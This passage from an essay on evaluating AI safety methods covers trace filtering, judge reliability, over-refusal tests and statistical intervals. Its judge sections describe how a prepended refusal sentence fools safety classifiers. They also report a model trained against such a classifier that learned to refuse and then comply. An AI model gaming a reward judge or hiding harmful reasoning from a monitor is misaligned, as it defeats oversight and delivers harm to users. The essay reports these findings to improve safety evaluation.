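The judge should score the answer without seeing the trace, because careful-sounding reasons might make a harmful answer look better. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), a study of how instructions to pursue profit affect models, rescored all 3,600 trials with the traces hidden. The main effect went from 6.8 percentage points to 6.7, and 94% of the labels stayed the same.

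### An invented case

The following numbers are invented. A developer tests a text filter and a revision method on 1,000 harmful requests and sorts the outputs by whether the trace, the answer or both are harmful.

| Condition | Both harmful | Leaks | Escapes | Both safe | All harmful traces | All harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 120 | 80 | 20 | 780 | 200 | 140 |
| Text filter, old answer kept | 10 | 5 | 130 | 855 | 15 | 140 |
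| Revision, new answer | 30 | 40 | 25 | 905 | 70 | 55 |

The filter removes 92.5% of the harmful traces, compared with 65% for revision, but it doesn't prevent any harmful answers. Revision reduces harmful answers by 61%.

The trace score is the wrong measure, and the filter looks best on it because the filter deletes the text that the score counts, whether or not the answer depended on that text. Of the 185 traces it cleaned, 75 were leaks, which became safe outputs, and 110 came before harmful answers, which became escapes. A monitor that read only traces could have caught 120 of the 140 harmful answers before filtering, but only 10 afterwards.

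Combining the two scores doesn't show whether behaviour became safer. The filter raises the share of outputs with a safe trace and a safe answer from 78% to 85.5%, but users still receive all 140 harmful answers. Cleaning the 75 leaks does help if users can read the traces, so the developer should report both totals.

The revision totals also don't show how many answers changed in each direction. Harmful answers fell by 85, which could mean that 85 became safe, or that 100 became safe and 15 safe ones became harmful. At least five of the 25 escapes must be new. A published count of how many outputs moved from each class to each other class would show what happened. The table also lacks a neutral rewrite for comparison. If neutral rewrites with new answers had produced 125 harmful answers, correcting the reasons would account for 70 of the 85 prevented, and answering again for the other 15.

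### Judges that reward the sound of a refusal

All these counts depend on a judge, and its errors distort the comparison most when the constraint changes how often it makes them. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared its judge, GPT-4o-mini, with human raters on 200 responses. They disagreed on 14, and in 13 of those the judge had passed a response that the humans considered unsafe. The paper argues that its reported improvements are conservative because the judge misses more harmful responses from the model that produces more of them. This is true only if the judge misses about the same share of harmful responses from both models.

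A change of style can alter the share of harmful answers that a judge finds. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 responses, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports or stories. People labelled the new versions almost exactly as they had labelled the originals, but the HarmBench classifier missed 12% of the harmful originals and 36% of their story versions. WildGuard's miss rate rose from 2% to 12%. These rates come from only 50 harmful responses, but the effect could be large in practice. At the HarmBench classifier's rates, a judge would find about 123 of the 140 harmful answers in the invented case, but only about 90 if they were rewritten as stories. Harm would seem to have fallen by 27%, though only the style had changed.

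Refusals can mislead judges even more. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) added sentences such as "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request" to harmful responses and left the rest of the text unchanged. WildGuard had classified only 67.4% of the original responses as harmful. Adding that sentence at the start changed its verdict from harmful to unharmful in 37.7% of all cases, more than half of those it had caught. Three control sentences, including one about the capital of France, together changed only 0.7% of its verdicts.

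The likely cause is WildGuard's training data, which contain 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, all labelled unharmful, so the guard had no example of a response that refuses and then helps. Llama Guard 3, which several of the safety studies above used as a judge, was less vulnerable. Its 8-billion-parameter version changed 6.4% of its verdicts when a refusal came at the start and 10.6% when it came at the end. On a second dataset, the figures were 12.2% and 23.9%. Two guards trained on more varied safe responses reacted only slightly more to refusals than to the control sentences.

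General-purpose models have the same weakness. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked eleven of them to compare a text with a copy that began with an apology. The correct verdict was a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo almost always preferred the copy. In a more realistic test, adding apologies to one model's answers raised its win rate against another model by up to 15 points. Command R preferred answers without the apology, and Command R Plus hardly reacted. The judges that agreed best with people were not reliably the hardest to mislead. These models are now old, but the results show that high agreement with people doesn't rule out the problem.

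Judges can also overestimate harm. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) found that language models prompted as judges recognise refusals well but give high harm scores to replies that promise help but give none, such as "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" with nothing after it. A constraint that deleted such openings would lower the harm score without removing any harmful information.

Safety training often teaches a model to write warnings and refusals, so the constrained outputs may contain more of the phrases that mislead judges. A tester can check for this with little effort by adding a refusal to a set of known harmful answers, separately adding an irrelevant sentence to the same answers, and counting how many verdicts change in each case. The test should also include safe answers. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) found that one guard, PolyGuard, seemed good at catching harm in three kinds of role-play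 only because it also flagged at least 98.7% of the safe responses.

### Judges from outside the training

If the judge also supplied the training reward, the model may have learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model with WildGuard as the reward and scored its outputs with two judges not used in training. By the scores of one judge, gpt-oss-120b, harmful answers that WildGuard had confidently passed rose from 0.95% to 2.01% of responses to harmful requests in one of two runs, while the rise in the other run was not statistically significant. Most of these answers opened with a refusal and then gave the user what they asked for, the pattern that Feng, Zang and colleagues had shown WildGuard misses.

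The other outside judge, Qwen3Guard, labelled only 18 of 310 such answers unsafe. A judge kept out of training can therefore still miss unsafe answers if it shares a weakness with the judge that gave the rewards. Nobody checked these answers by hand, so gpt-oss may instead have been too strict.

Human checks of Jev, a commercial model used as another reward judge in the same study, show that outside judges can be too strict. Two people reviewed responses that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged, and only 13.3% received a final label of harmful. The reviewers often disagreed, and their kappa of 0.21 was not far above chance. Of ten responses that Jev had passed but people called harmful, the stronger judges GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one.

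Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), three judges agreed unanimously on only about 22% of responses across fifteen tests of safety and ability, but the headline results use majority votes, which don't show this disagreement. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges agreed almost unanimously on some requests and were still wrong. Four judges did only slightly better than guessing on its set of human-labelled outputs. But people labelled only outputs that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This leaves out the plain refusals that most judges get right, so the result applies only to difficult cases.

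Outside judges can still provide useful evidence about which method is better. *ShallowDefend* (2026) tested two versions of a safety method with five judges on five sets of requests. One version ranked first or second in all 25 comparisons, while the other ranked below second in nine. The paper therefore claims only that the first version's results don't depend on the judge.

People should also label a random sample from each condition, including answers that the judge passed, without knowing which condition each answer came from. In the invented case, the judge passes 945 answers after revision. If people read 100 of these and find none harmful, the true rate could still be about 3%, which would mean the judge missed about 28 harmful answers. The total would then be about 83, still well below the original 140.

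Judges may be least reliable in cases like the letting agency's. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six judges on violent requests and on requests for regulated advice or automated decisions about people. The judges agreed more about safety on the violent requests. On the others, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most answers unsafe, while the other judges did not.

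The study also shows why percentage agreement can mislead. On advice and decisions, the judge Command-A gave matching safety verdicts in 98.7% of cases when the researchers translated the answers into other languages. But it gave nearly every answer the same label, so its agreement after correction for chance was only 0.09 out of 1. The agency can avoid much of this problem by comparing rejection rates for similar applicants, which doesn't require a judge to decide what is safe.

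### Harmless requests that look harmful

The test also needs harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and the result can depend heavily on which ones the tester chooses. Lee and colleagues trained a Qwen model with Jev's scores as the reward. In one run, its refusal rate on XSTest's 250 harmless requests rose from 8.4% to 10.0%, or by four requests. On OR-Bench-Hard's 1,319 requests, the rate rose from 17.9% to 47.8%.

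Refusal and harm need separate labels. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found that when a model without safety prompts didn't refuse a harmful request, WildGuard judged its response harmful only 62% of the time, so subtracting the refusal rate from 100% would overstate the harm. Added wording can also make refusal labels wrong. In the experiment by Feng, Zang and colleagues, at least one of three added sentences made WildGuard relabel 51.5% of the harmful responses as refusals, although the rest of each response was unchanged. On harmless requests, the same mistake would count an answer that apologises and then helps as an over-refusal.

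### How small a loss of accuracy can a test detect?

Researchers often say that a method preserves accuracy because the score hardly changed. How much this means depends on the number of problems. If two equally good models each solve a share p of n problems, the typical chance difference between independent runs, called the standard error, is

SE = √(2p(1 − p) / n)

With 500 problems and 80% correct, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 2.5 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the scores can differ by up to about 5 points by chance.

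This formula assumes that each model gets its own sample of problems. Usually both get the same ones, and a tester can then compare the results problem by problem, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends. If a share b of the problems goes from right to wrong and a share c goes from wrong to right, the standard error becomes

SE = √((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

Suppose 5% of the 500 answers change from right to wrong and 4% change from wrong to right. The score falls by one percentage point, with an interval of about 2.6 points either side, so the true effect could be anything from a loss of 3.6 points to a gain of 1.6.

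The next table applies the same percentages to three common tests.

| Test | Problems | Value of one problem (points) | Interval, independent runs (points) | Interval, same problems (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 3.3 | ±20 | ±11 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 0.5 | ±7.9 | ±4.2 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 0.2 | ±5.0 | ±2.6 |

The AIME intervals are rough, since 5% of 30 problems is only 1.5 problems, but repeated runs confirm that scores on such small sets vary widely. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points for nine models run with 20 random seeds each, with the most variation on the smallest tests. In the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), one DeepSeek model's score on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 ranged from 30% to 70%.

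Averaging several attempts at each problem reduces this variation. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), AIME 2024 scores averaged over eight attempts had a standard deviation of only 2.0 points. More attempts give a better estimate of how a model does on those 30 problems, but they don't show how it would do on other problems.

A small test can also account for most of the uncertainty in an average. Suppose a study takes an equally weighted average of the three tests in the table and HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, with one attempt at each problem and the same rates of change. The interval for the average would be about 3.2 points either side, and AIME alone would contribute nearly three-quarters of the variance. The study could not distinguish a loss of 0.86 points, the figure reported for Chain-of-Guardrail, from no loss or from a loss of 4 points.

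Even these intervals may be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. Its method compares two samples from the same model to see how large a difference appears when nothing has changed. It also sets in advance the largest difference that will count as equivalent.

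A claim that accuracy is preserved should work the same way. The developer chooses the largest acceptable loss before the test, and makes the claim only if the whole interval rules out a larger loss. In the example with 500 problems, the developer could claim a loss of less than 4 points, but not of less than 3. The test would need about 3,450 problems to narrow the interval to one point either side at the same rates of change. On AIME alone, a measured loss of one point would be compatible with a true loss of nearly 12.
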